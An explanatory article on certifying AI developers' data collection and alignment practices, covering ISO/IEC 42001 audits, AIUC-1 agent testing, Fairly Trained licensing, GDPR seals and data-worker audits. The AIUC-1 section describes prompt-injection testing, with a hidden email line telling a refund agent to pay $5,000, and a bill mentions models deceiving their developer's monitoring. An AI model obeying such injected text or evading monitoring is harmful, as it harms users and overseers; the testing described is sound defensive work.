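# Certification schemes for ethical data collection and AI alignment practices

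## What certification is and why it is proposed for AI developers

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a company, product, process or person meets stated criteria. Examples include the Fairtrade label on coffee and the ISO 9001 certificates that manufacturers show customers as evidence of quality control. Since about 2018, governments, researchers and professional bodies have proposed certificates for artificial intelligence too. Obvious candidates for certification are how a developer obtained its training data and what it does to make its systems behave as intended. Both happen inside the company, so customers and regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own account.

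### Who does what

A certification scheme is the full set of rules for one kind of certificate, including the criteria, the evidence required, and the terms of renewal and withdrawal. The standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose *Conformity assessment* (2020) distinguishes several roles. A scheme owner writes and maintains the rules. An auditor gathers evidence about the applicant and compares it with the criteria. The certification body, or certifier, reviews the auditor's findings and grants or refuses the certificate. An accreditation body, or accreditor, checks the certifier, and its accreditation is a formal statement that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. UKAS accredits certifiers in Britain, and ANAB does so in the United States.

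One organisation can do several of these jobs, but this can create a conflict of interest. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviews seven early programmes and raises concerns about a planned Danish label for IT security and responsible data use. A single body, funded by certification fees, would have set the criteria, reviewed the applications and performed the audits, giving it a reason to keep its own test easy. The jobs are separate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how a company manages its AI work. ISO and IEC wrote the criteria, private firms such as the British Standards Institution audit and certify, and UKAS has accredited that institution, according to CEPA, a think tank. Despite the phrase "ISO certified", ISO itself does not certify anyone.

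A company can also check itself and announce the result, which ISO/IEC call a declaration, or first-party statement. When a customer checks a supplier, the check is second-party. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user of the product, and only a third party's statement counts as certification. (Cihon and colleagues also use the term "self-certification" for what ISO/IEC call a declaration.) Under these definitions, a consultant whom a developer hires and controls is doing a first-party check, even if the consultant appears independent. A regulator that inspects products on behalf of consumers is doing a second-party check, because it stands in for the users.

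Certification is not always the right choice among these. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), by CASCO, the ISO committee responsible for such standards, bases the choice on the level of risk, what customers and regulators require, and how much independence is needed.

People often use "certification" loosely to mean an audit, a licence or a rating. An audit is an examination, and a certificate is a statement that may follow it. Illinois, for instance, now requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but a developer can meet that kind of requirement without holding a certificate. A licence is official permission that a company must have to do the work at all, whereas a company without a certificate can usually keep selling. Auditors can also be licensed. A draft federal bill, the "Great American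 AI Act", would have the US government license the organisations that audit developers (DLA Piper, 2026). A rating places something on a scale, whereas a plain certificate tells a buyer only that the applicant met the standard, not by how much. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, which Agarwal and Nene (2025) use as a case in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*.

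### Data collection and alignment, and why outsiders cannot see them

Ethical data collection means obtaining training data in a way that respects the people it comes from and the people who prepare it. It includes consent or a licence from whoever holds rights in the material, privacy for anyone the data describes, and decent pay and conditions for data workers, who label examples and filter out disturbing content. All of this depends on data provenance, the record of where data came from, under what terms, and what the developer did to it afterwards. A company that builds a music generator, for example, would meet the licensing part of this definition if it signed contracts with labels and songwriters, trained only on the recordings those contracts cover, and kept a list matching each recording to its permission.

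Alignment practices are what a developer does to make its AI systems behave as intended, and to find out when they do not. Such failures can be serious. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Trahan's office that she has since revised, counted among "critical safety incidents" the loss of control of a model and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring. One alignment practice is to let outsiders test a model before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety issues through such testing, and that developers fixed them before releasing the models.

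Even a careful customer cannot simply observe these things. Cihon and colleagues explain why with two terms from research on quality labels. Credence attributes are qualities that outsiders can establish only through repeated observation or at great expense. For example, a single applicant cannot tell whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, but a tester who submits thousands of applications can. Potemkin attributes, named after the sham villages said to have been put up to impress Catherine the Great, cannot be established by outside observation at all, because the evidence exists only inside the company. Cihon and colleagues give the examples of how a company made its product and how thoroughly it tested it. Customers cannot tell from a chatbot's answers what the developer paid its annotators, or whether anyone ran the safety tests described on its website.

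Most of ethical data collection is of the Potemkin kind, and an inspector with access to the files and contracts can in principle check much of it. Alignment is harder to certify because even the developer, which has a record of what it did, may not know whether it worked. Brundage and colleagues give the limits of developers' own understanding as one reason for bringing in outside auditors, but outsiders have no tool that removes the problem. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still described it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A certifier can therefore vouch for a developer's practices with more confidence than for the behaviour of its models.

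Brundage and colleagues explain why publishing everything, though the simplest solution, would not be enough. Some details are legitimately confidential because a thief or an attacker could use them, and others mean little without expert interpretation. What companies do publish rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. These problems make it appealing to have an intermediary examine the private evidence and publish a conclusion.

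### The market for lemons

The economic argument for such an intermediary begins with Akerlof (1970). *The Market for "Lemons"* analyzes markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer would value it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But buyers know only the price and the average quality of the cars on offer, not the quality of any individual car.

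At a price p, the owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth p or less to them. The average quality for sale is therefore p/2, and a buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the better cars drop out and the average falls with it, so nobody trades at any price. In Akerlof's example, the lost value averages half a unit per car, because the average car has quality 1 and would have been worth 1.5 to its buyer.

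Trade resumes once both sides have the same information, even if, as Akerlof notes, they share only a rough estimate of each car's quality. So to be useful, a certificate has to narrow the gap between what the seller and the buyer know, but it does not have to remove all doubt about the product.

Two AI developers could be in the same position as the car owners. One has paid for licences and spent months on testing, while the other took what it could find online and tested little. Both publish the same assurances. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay them the same, so the careful developer earns nothing from the extra money it spent. Brundage and colleagues make this argument about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They say that responsible firms carry higher safety costs, while less cautious rivals can make similar claims more cheaply.

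The used-car analogy fits AI developers imperfectly, because a car's quality is fixed when it reaches the market, whereas a developer decides each year how much care to take. Careful firms are therefore more likely to stay in business and gradually spend less on care than to leave the market. Akerlof also recognized that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for one seller's good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group.

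The other adjustment seems more important for anyone designing a scheme. The buyer of a lemon suffers from it, but when a developer trains on songs without permission, the songwriters lose and the customer may get a product that is just as good or better. Self-interest alone will not make that customer pay extra for ethically collected data, so demand has to come from something else, such as conscience, fear of lawsuits, or a purchasing rule that requires the certificate. With alignment, the customer does share the risk, but so do many people who never bought the product.

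Certification is one of several remedies Akerlof lists. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by shopping elsewhere. Both work only if the defect is discovered after the sale. Drivers notice a bad gearbox, but an unlicensed training set may never be discovered. Cihon and colleagues add that liability after the fact is a poor safeguard where the first harm could be catastrophic. A certifier can check for problems before they cause harm. But Akerlof wrote, in a passage about schools, that whoever certifies "must be credible". A diploma from a school that employers distrust does little for even an able graduate. He also warned that the institutions that arise to solve the problem can themselves become concentrations of power.

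### What the argument needs

A certification scheme can fail even when every auditor does an honest job, because a developer can meet the criteria without fulfilling the scheme's purpose. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling. For example, if a scheme requires a written copyright policy, a developer could write an excellent one and still train on a library of pirated books. The Illinois audits may have the same problem. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that they compare a developer with its own published safety framework and do not establish whether its safeguards are adequate. The criteria have to track the quality that people care about, but there is no agreed way to measure alignment.

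The checking must also be honest. Otherwise the certificate stops matching the facts, a problem called symbol-substance decoupling. Drawing on management research, Cihon and colleagues advise that assessors be qualified and independent, return repeatedly, and collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Failing should have real consequences for the applicant. But an assessment so onerous that good companies stay away defeats its purpose, and it is not obvious how demanding a scheme can be when it needs access to a developer's most closely guarded files.

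Finally, customers have to understand what the mark means. Several of the largest AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to CEPA, these confirm that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. They do not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude, so a customer would be wrong to treat one as a guarantee of safety. Cihon and colleagues conclude that customers must demand *good* certification, and that they need some education to do so.

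There is evidence from other fields that certificates can be informative. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, in which certified companies more often had environmental practices in place, and companies with those practices performed better. This correlation is most of what matters to a buyer choosing a supplier. It is weaker evidence that certification *makes* companies behave better, since well-run companies may be more likely to apply. Some of the cited studies also found that firms with higher revenues adopted standards more substantively, which suggests that money explains part of the pattern.

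### From ethics labels to audit laws

The first AI schemes, between 2018 and 2021, were mostly ethics labels and proposals for them. Australia's Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, suggested a "Turing Certification" in 2018. The European Commission's White Paper on AI followed in 2020, and the engineers' association IEEE and the Danish coalition were developing their own marks. Malta's government launched a voluntary scheme in the summer of 2020, but it had yet to receive an application when Cihon and colleagues wrote in May 2021. They also found that none of the seven programmes certified the process of developing AI, which includes both data collection and alignment practices.

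Process has since received more attention. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 and followed it in 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that certify against it. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for training on licensed data, started in 2024. The first European standard written to support the EU's AI Act came out in July 2026. That same month, the governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law, which the law firm Cooley (2026) interprets as a move away from self-reported compliance. Virginia has ordered a feasibility study of independent verification. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the deadline for the state's register of auditors.

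## Deciding what the certificate covers

Before writing any criteria, the designer of a scheme has to decide what the certificate will cover. It could be a company's management system, meaning its documented policies, responsibilities and routines for a given subject, or it could be a particular model, product, dataset or person.

Four kinds of certificate could apply to a company that sells a chatbot to pharmacies. For a management system certificate, an auditor would ask who is responsible for the risk of a wrong dose and whether staff follow the procedure for dealing with one. For a product certificate, a tester would put thousands of dosage questions to the chatbot and count the errors. For a dataset certificate, an inspector would check whether the company holds licences for the medical texts in the training data. For a personal certificate, an examiner would test what the engineers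 know. None of these certificates implies another, because a well-qualified engineer can still train a model on pirated textbooks, and a model can get the dose wrong even if all its training texts were licensed.

| Object | What the auditor examines | What the certificate supports | What it leaves open | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Policies, records, interviews with staff | The company has routines for managing AI risks and follows them | Whether the routines are strict enough, and how any one model behaves | Slowly, unless the company reorganises or lets the routines lapse |
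| Model or product | Test results for a named version | That version passed those tests | Behaviour outside the tests, and where the training data came from | Quickly, with the next change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
| Dataset | Licences, consent records, a list of contents | The developer had permission for the listed material | Whether the developer also trained on something else | When the developer adds data or a licence ends |
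| Person | Exams, training, work experience | The person had the required knowledge | What the employer lets that person do | Over a few years, as methods change |

Certifying a dataset does not show that the developer trained on nothing else. A scheme therefore has to tie the data to a model or a company, as Fairly Trained does by certifying companies.

Certifying a product takes more groundwork than certifying a management system. Agarwal and Nene put certification last, after a law, a standard, a test procedure and tools for measuring the result, in that order. India's fairness rating has a published test procedure, but alignment has no agreed one, so a product certificate for alignment would rest on whatever tests the scheme owner chose. Auditors can start assessing a management system without an agreed test of the model, which may be why the largest developers began with ISO/IEC 42001,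 a management system standard.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its audit

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI work, assess the risks and the likely effects on people, decide how much risk it will accept, monitor its systems and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists possible controls, including some on how the company acquires data and records its provenance. The company picks the controls that its risk assessment calls for and lists them in a statement of applicability. Manimbo (2026) explains in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard does not regulate an AI system's outputs or prescribe technical methods. He runs the AI practice at Schellman, a firm that audits companies against the standard.

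The audit has two stages. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, puts stage 1 at one or two days. The auditor reads the policies, the risk and impact assessment methods, and the statement of applicability. The company then usually has four to twelve weeks to fix any gaps. Stage 2 takes three days to nine or more. The auditor interviews the people who run the controls and looks for evidence that the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year that takes about a third as long and often covers only a sample of the controls.

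NABCB, India's accreditor of certification bodies, lists the rules certifiers must follow in its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The people who decide on certification must not have carried out the audit. The certifier must verify that any major failure has been corrected before it grants the certificate, but for a minor failure it needs only an acceptable plan for correction. During stage 2, the auditors also check whether the client follows its own policies and procedures. According to a note in the checklist, this is not a legal compliance audit.

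Under the rules on confidential material, the client reports before the audit anything it cannot show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. So a developer could obtain the certificate without any auditor opening its training data. That is defensible for a standard about management, but readers should not treat the certificate as a finding about the data.

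A company can also conform while its model behaves badly. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gets the dose wrong in one answer out of 200. The company has identified this risk, decided to tolerate an error rate of up to 1%, and put someone in charge of tracking it. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so an auditor who finds all this in order has no obvious reason to refuse the certificate. If the rate rises to 3% and staff notice and start correcting it, the company still conforms, although pharmacists are getting bad advice in the meantime. The auditor would object if nobody had assessed the risk, or if staff had ignored the company's own limit. Auditors must also check that the company has identified the controls its risk assessment makes necessary, so they can challenge a careless assessment.

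Certifiers disclose this limit, at least in the small print. In Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, EY CertifyPoint disclaims any assurance about the organisation's performance.

### Who holds it, and for what

CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders in 2026. What they publish about the scope varies a lot.

Some certificates list specific products. In November 2024, AWS announced a certificate for Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. By May 2026, CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, counted eight certified Microsoft products, including GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry. Customers who build on these products do not inherit the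 certificate. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that no customer becomes certified "by association".

OpenAI's wording is broader. Its *Security & privacy* describes a management system "covering OpenAI's consumer and business AI products and models", but gives no certifier, date or statement of applicability. *Product compliance status* (2026), OpenAI's table matching products to audits, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so customers cannot use it to check whether a particular product is covered.

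The scope of Anthropic's certificate is the hardest to establish from public pages. When Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate, it named Schellman as the certifier but did not say which products or activities the certificate covered. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a support article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of its consumer products to a separate article. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has a date and a general description of the standard, but no scope. Customers who want to know whether the certificate covers the training of Claude have to get the certificate through Anthropic's Trust Center or ask Schellman. Under the rules NABCB reproduces, a certifier normally has to disclose a client's scope on request.

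None of these scope descriptions mentions how the company obtained its training data. Google (2024) nevertheless told customers that the certificate "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". This seems to conflict with the rules, which forbid clients from implying that the certifier has certified a product. Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, warned in *Schellman CEO* that when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Her firm sells these assessments, so the warning goes somewhat against its interest.

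### Reading a scope statement

ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, published a fuller scope statement than most, in a footnote to its announcement.

The certificate is "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI". It therefore covers the management system, and the products only define where that system operates. The word "including" precedes "the agents, tools, and utilities", so the list may not be complete. A buyer of another ServiceNow feature would have to ask whether it falls within the scope.

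These tools use "internally developed and third-party AI models". An auditor can ask how ServiceNow's engineers chose the data for the models they build. For third-party models, the auditor can check how ServiceNow selects and supervises suppliers, but not how those suppliers train their models, because the audit doesn't cover other companies.

ServiceNow holds the certificate "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider". Roughly, a producer develops AI systems and a provider supplies them to others. The statement leaves out the role of AI user, so the certificate presumably would not cover ServiceNow's use of another firm's AI to screen its own job applicants. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, includes "custom homegrown models" in the scope but lists the company only as a provider and user. A buyer should ask why it omits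 the producer role, which is the most relevant to training.

Finally, ServiceNow refers to its statement of applicability, "version 1.0, dated Aug. 22, 2025". A reader could learn from that document whether ServiceNow applies the controls on data provenance, but the footnote does not include it.

| Claim | Does the scope statement support it? |
|---|---|
| ServiceNow has routines for managing the risks of its AI products, and an auditor found that they meet the standard | Yes |
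| ServiceNow records where the training data for its own models came from | Only if the statement of applicability includes that control |
| ServiceNow had permission to use all of that data | No |
| Its suppliers obtained their training data ethically | No |
| The people who labelled the data received decent pay | No |
| ServiceNow tests its agents before release | Only if the statement of applicability includes testing, and even then not that the results were good |
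| The agents behave as intended | No |

The footnote fully supports one of the seven claims, and two others depend on a document that the buyer has to request. ServiceNow is not hiding anything, and its footnote is more informative than what several larger companies publish. But most readers probably stop at the main text above it, where the company writes that the certificate "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards".

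### Testing agents under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. According to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, the January 2026 version has 49 controls under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and risks to society.

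A vendor first works with AIUC to close gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. AIUC then attacks the agent to look for made-up facts, leaked data, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools, according to an article by Schellman that the Cloud Security Alliance republished. Its testers also try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a refund agent might receive an email with a hidden line telling it to pay the sender $5,000. An outside auditor then examines the evidence against the standard. Schellman was the first firm AIUC approved for this, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers an audit of the operational controls.

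AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits, so a vendor that changes its agent the day after a test can run the new version for up to three months before anyone retests it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the wait for a scheduled audit can be about a year, and that audit may not involve testing the product at all. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, not the quarterly tests, and he advises buyers to ask for the evidence from the latest retest.

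Zeltser also finds gaps in what AIUC-1 covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A buyer who sees only "the agent" in the scope, with no model version or list of tools, should assume that the certified agent may differ from the product on offer. Documents alone can also satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, so those controls can still have the weakness that testing was meant to avoid.

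His largest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass. The founders reply that lax certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay out when a certified agent caused a loss. This gives AIUC a reason to care about insured losses, but less reason to care about uninsured harm, which could easily include the use of unlicensed training data. LatticeFlow AI's summary of the data and privacy controls covers leaks, exposed intellectual property and misuse of personal data, so the controls seem mostly meant to protect the businesses and people who use the agent. The summary does not mention whether the developer had permission to use its training data.

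### Is the management system the right thing to certify?

In 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, and by 2026 it also offered Anthropic's Claude, as Neowin reported. Microsoft kept its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout. According to Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit*, the surveillance audit in March 2026 recorded no failures to meet the standard and no suggestions for improvement. The certificate carried over because it covers the management system, and Microsoft could apply the same routines to the new models. A product certificate would have required new tests when Claude was added.

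This durability is an advantage when developers replace their models several times a year. Certifiers can also do the work now, with methods they already use for information security. Manimbo adds that many AI failures come from organisational weaknesses, such as unclear accountability or poor oversight, as well as from algorithms. He gives no figures and his firm sells the audits, but the point is plausible, because better tests will not help much if nobody is responsible for acting on a bad result.

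But Copilot's customers couldn't learn from the certificate whether Claude behaves as well in that product as OpenAI's models do. The clean audit is also hard to interpret. AWS also reported no findings at its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, and the published results don't show whether both companies are very well run or the audits are easy to pass.

A more serious problem is that certification gives companies an incentive to write cautious policies. Stage 2 partly compares a company with its own policies, so a developer that promises little and does it can have an easier audit than one that promises a lot and sometimes falls short. Companies can also choose a convenient scope, which Manimbo presents as a benefit. The rules for certifiers limit this by requiring the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, but the certifier has to judge what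 is significant.

A designer could keep the management system as the base but make certain controls compulsory, such as a provenance record for every training dataset and a test report for every model release. The scheme could refuse any statement of applicability that left them out. Technical tests in the style of AIUC-1 could then cover named versions, with an expiry date tied to the next update. Zeltser similarly suggests that buyers look for ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 together, because the first covers the organisation and the second covers the agent. Even a vendor with both certificates, though, may have shown only that it follows its own policy on training data.

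## Writing the criteria for data collection

People do not agree on what "ethical" means for training data. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which reports a survey on how companies develop AI, gives OLMo as an example of a model trained on ethically collected data. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo on Dolma, a dataset that anyone can download and inspect. But most of Dolma's text comes from web crawls, and most of the people who wrote it never agreed to its use, so Fairly Trained would have to turn OLMo down. Calling the data ethically collected still makes sense, since OLMo's developers were unusually open about it.

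A scheme needs requirements that an applicant can pass or fail, with separate requirements for each subject. Each requirement can be loose or strict.

| Subject | Loose criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The developer obtained every copy lawfully and respected opt-outs | Every work is licensed for training, openly licensed, in the public domain or the developer's own |
| Privacy | The developer has a legal basis for using personal data, filters out obvious identifiers and answers deletion requests | The data includes nobody's personal details without that person's specific consent |
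| Labour | Contracts require suppliers to obey local labour law | Every data worker earns a local living wage after costs and unpaid time, and auditors confirm this with the workers |
| Provenance | The developer publishes a summary of its sources | The developer has a record for every file: its source, its terms, how it was processed and which models trained on it |

### Permission from rights-holders

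Ed Newton-Rex, a computer scientist who had left Stability AI over its use of unlicensed work, launched Fairly Trained in January 2024. Its *Licensed Model Certification* accepts four kinds of training data: material provided for training under a contract with someone who has the necessary rights, material under a suitable open licence, material in the public domain worldwide, and material the developer owns. Fairly Trained will not certify a model whose developer relies on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

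The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on, and to any model that generated its synthetic data. So a company cannot pass by licensing 10,000 songs and adding a million more from a generator trained on unlicensed music. This rule could disqualify even obvious candidates for a strict certificate, such as Adobe Firefly. *Dream machine* (2026) lists Firefly, Getty Images' generator and Moonvalley's video model among systems trained on licensed material, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney.

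An applicant to Fairly Trained fills in a short form, then answers written questions about its data and internal controls. It must have a "robust process" for checking what rights its data suppliers hold and another for recording what data went into each model, although the published requirements do not define "robust". Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate every year and can withdraw one if it learns something that would have changed its decision to certify. A company with revenue under $100,000 pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, while one with revenue above $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

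Those fees would not pay for anyone to check millions of files. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex called the process largely "trust-based" and said that Fairly Trained did not inspect applicants' systems. He thought this was adequate for now because companies that train without permission are "pretty open about it". That is plausible while the certificate brings little reward, but more companies would have a reason to lie if large customers began to require it.

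An undated list from Fairly Trained names 13 certified companies. Eleven make music or soundscapes, Voicemod makes voice tools, and 273 Ventures makes KL3M, a language model. The list omits Bria, an image company certified at the launch, as well as Jen and Kits AI, which hold certificates for individual models. The list may be incomplete, or some certificates may have lapsed. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that products often combine several models trained on different data, so a company with a certificate for only one of them must tell users which parts are not certified.

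Early in 2024, Newton-Rex knew of no large language model that could meet the strict criterion. KL3M met it that March, according to the catalogue Data Licenses. But no frontier developer is on the list, and KL3M's passing does not show that a model as capable as ChatGPT could pass.

Far more developers could pass the loose criterion, which is close to what the EU expects. European copyright law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights-holder has opted out, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying. The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they crawl the web, to avoid known piracy sites, and to obey robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should not visit. They also promise to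 reduce the risk of infringing outputs and to accept complaints. However, *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that many content owners do not trust developers to honour their preferences. A scheme that relies on opt-outs should therefore require the crawler's logs as well as the written policy.

Even the strict criterion may be too weak for some creators. Fairly Trained counts a licence from a record label or stock-image library as consent, so a label could license a singer's recordings against her wishes and the developer would still pass. Fairly Trained acknowledges this objection in its *FAQs*. It replies that creators disagree about what consent should involve, that the certificate is not meant to end the debate, and that companies that license their data still differ in a key way from those that scrape it and claim fair use. I think this is a good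 defence of having the certificate, but the label's consent is still not the singer's. A scheme could go further by requiring the licensor to show that its contracts with creators cover AI training and that it told them about the deal.

Consent to training also does not settle who controls the resulting model. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes a dataset that the Serpentine gallery built with 15 UK choirs for AI training. The dataset has a data steward and a governance framework drawn up with legal advisers. Most licences are less elaborate, but a certifier could at least check whether a licence specifies the models and uses it covers.

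### How the developer got its copies

A certification scheme's criteria should cover both how a developer got a book and whether it may train on it, as *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded millions of copyrighted books from pirate sites, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use. According to his summary in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025), scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

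Suppose a developer has three copies of the same novel: one from a pirate site, one that it bought and scanned, and one that the publisher licensed for training. The model would learn much the same from each. Fairly Trained would accept only the licensed copy. A rule requiring lawful acquisition would also allow the scanned one, and a scheme that required only that the training be lawful might allow all three.

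An acquisition criterion should cover every copy the developer obtained for its AI work, including those it never used. In a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Alsup noted that Anthropic kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the statutory minimum of $750. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several class members or objectors have appealed, but the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave late November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments. Authors gave up claims about past copying and training but kept claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did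 from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement is not a licence, so Anthropic could not present the payment as permission under Fairly Trained's rules.

The case also shows that identifying the rights-holder can be complicated. Authors and publishers divide each payment according to their contracts, or they can choose a default split if the work is not educational. A special master settles disputes. A certifier that reviews book licences would face the same questions without a court to resolve them.

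### Privacy of people in the data

A copyright licence does not protect the people a text describes. A language model trained only on public-domain court decisions would pass the strict permission criterion, yet it could learn the names and medical histories of people who had sued their employers.

Under Article 42 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can get a certificate that particular processing operations comply with the regulation. The certificate lasts up to three years and does not reduce the company's legal responsibility. A data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, must approve the criteria. Article 43 requires certifiers to be accredited by a data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both.

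Uptake of GDPR certification has been slow. The regulation took effect in May 2018, but Luxembourg did not adopt the first national scheme, GDPR-CARPA, until May 2022. The European Data Protection Board approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, that October. Both are general schemes, not written specifically for AI.

In principle, Article 42 covers model training, because collecting personal data and training on it are both processing operations. A certifier could confirm that a developer had a legal basis for a training run and handled people's objections properly. Certifying the training run would not certify the finished model, which may itself contain personal data. In December 2024 the Board advised that authorities must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that it is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. A privacy certificate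 for a model would therefore need extraction tests as well as a review of documents.

A developer with a competent legal team can probably meet the loose privacy criterion. Almost no model trained on web text could meet the strict one, although a music generator trained on instrumental recordings might if the musicians had agreed. Consent must also be specific to count. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* points out that platforms may claim users' consent to AI training when ordinary users do not fully understand what they agreed to. A strict scheme should reject consent given only through general terms of service.

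### Treatment of data workers

Developers often hire data workers through contractors, who may subcontract the work. Nearly any developer could meet the loose labour criterion, because it is easy to add a contract clause requiring suppliers to obey the law.

Fairwork is a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. Its *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* sets out five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The process has four phases. Fairwork first maps the client's supply chain and reviews its policies, then draws up an improvement plan with the client. The client introduces the protections and trains its staff and suppliers, and Fairwork follows up with further audits. AI developers, labelling firms and any other organisation that buys data work can apply.

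Interviews with workers are an important part of the evidence because contracts can omit unpaid time. Suppose a worker earns $4 for an hour of labelling but spends another 20 minutes looking for the next task. Her real pay is $3 an hour, which is below a local minimum wage of $3.50 even though her contract appears to comply. When it rates gig-work platforms, Fairwork therefore looks at pay after work-related costs, and gives one point for reaching the minimum wage and another for reaching a living wage.

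Fairwork reports issuing 712 company ratings across more than 40 countries and consulting over 7,400 workers. These figures cover its method as a whole, so they do not show how many AI developers it has certified. It also awards badges at each stage, and a buyer could see a badge awarded for starting the process and think Fairwork had found that workers have good conditions. Fairwork also helps to write the improvement plan and later checks the result. ISO's rules forbid management system certifiers from doing this kind of consulting for their clients.

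### Provenance records

Without provenance records, an auditor has little way to check the other criteria. Public summaries provide some of this information. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that such disclosures are too vague to be useful to creators. For example, a photographer who reads that a dataset includes copyrighted images still doesn't know whether it includes hers.

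The EU requires more. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. They name the large public datasets they used, describe their licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. The photographer might now find the website that hosts her work, but she could not confirm that a particular picture was in the data.

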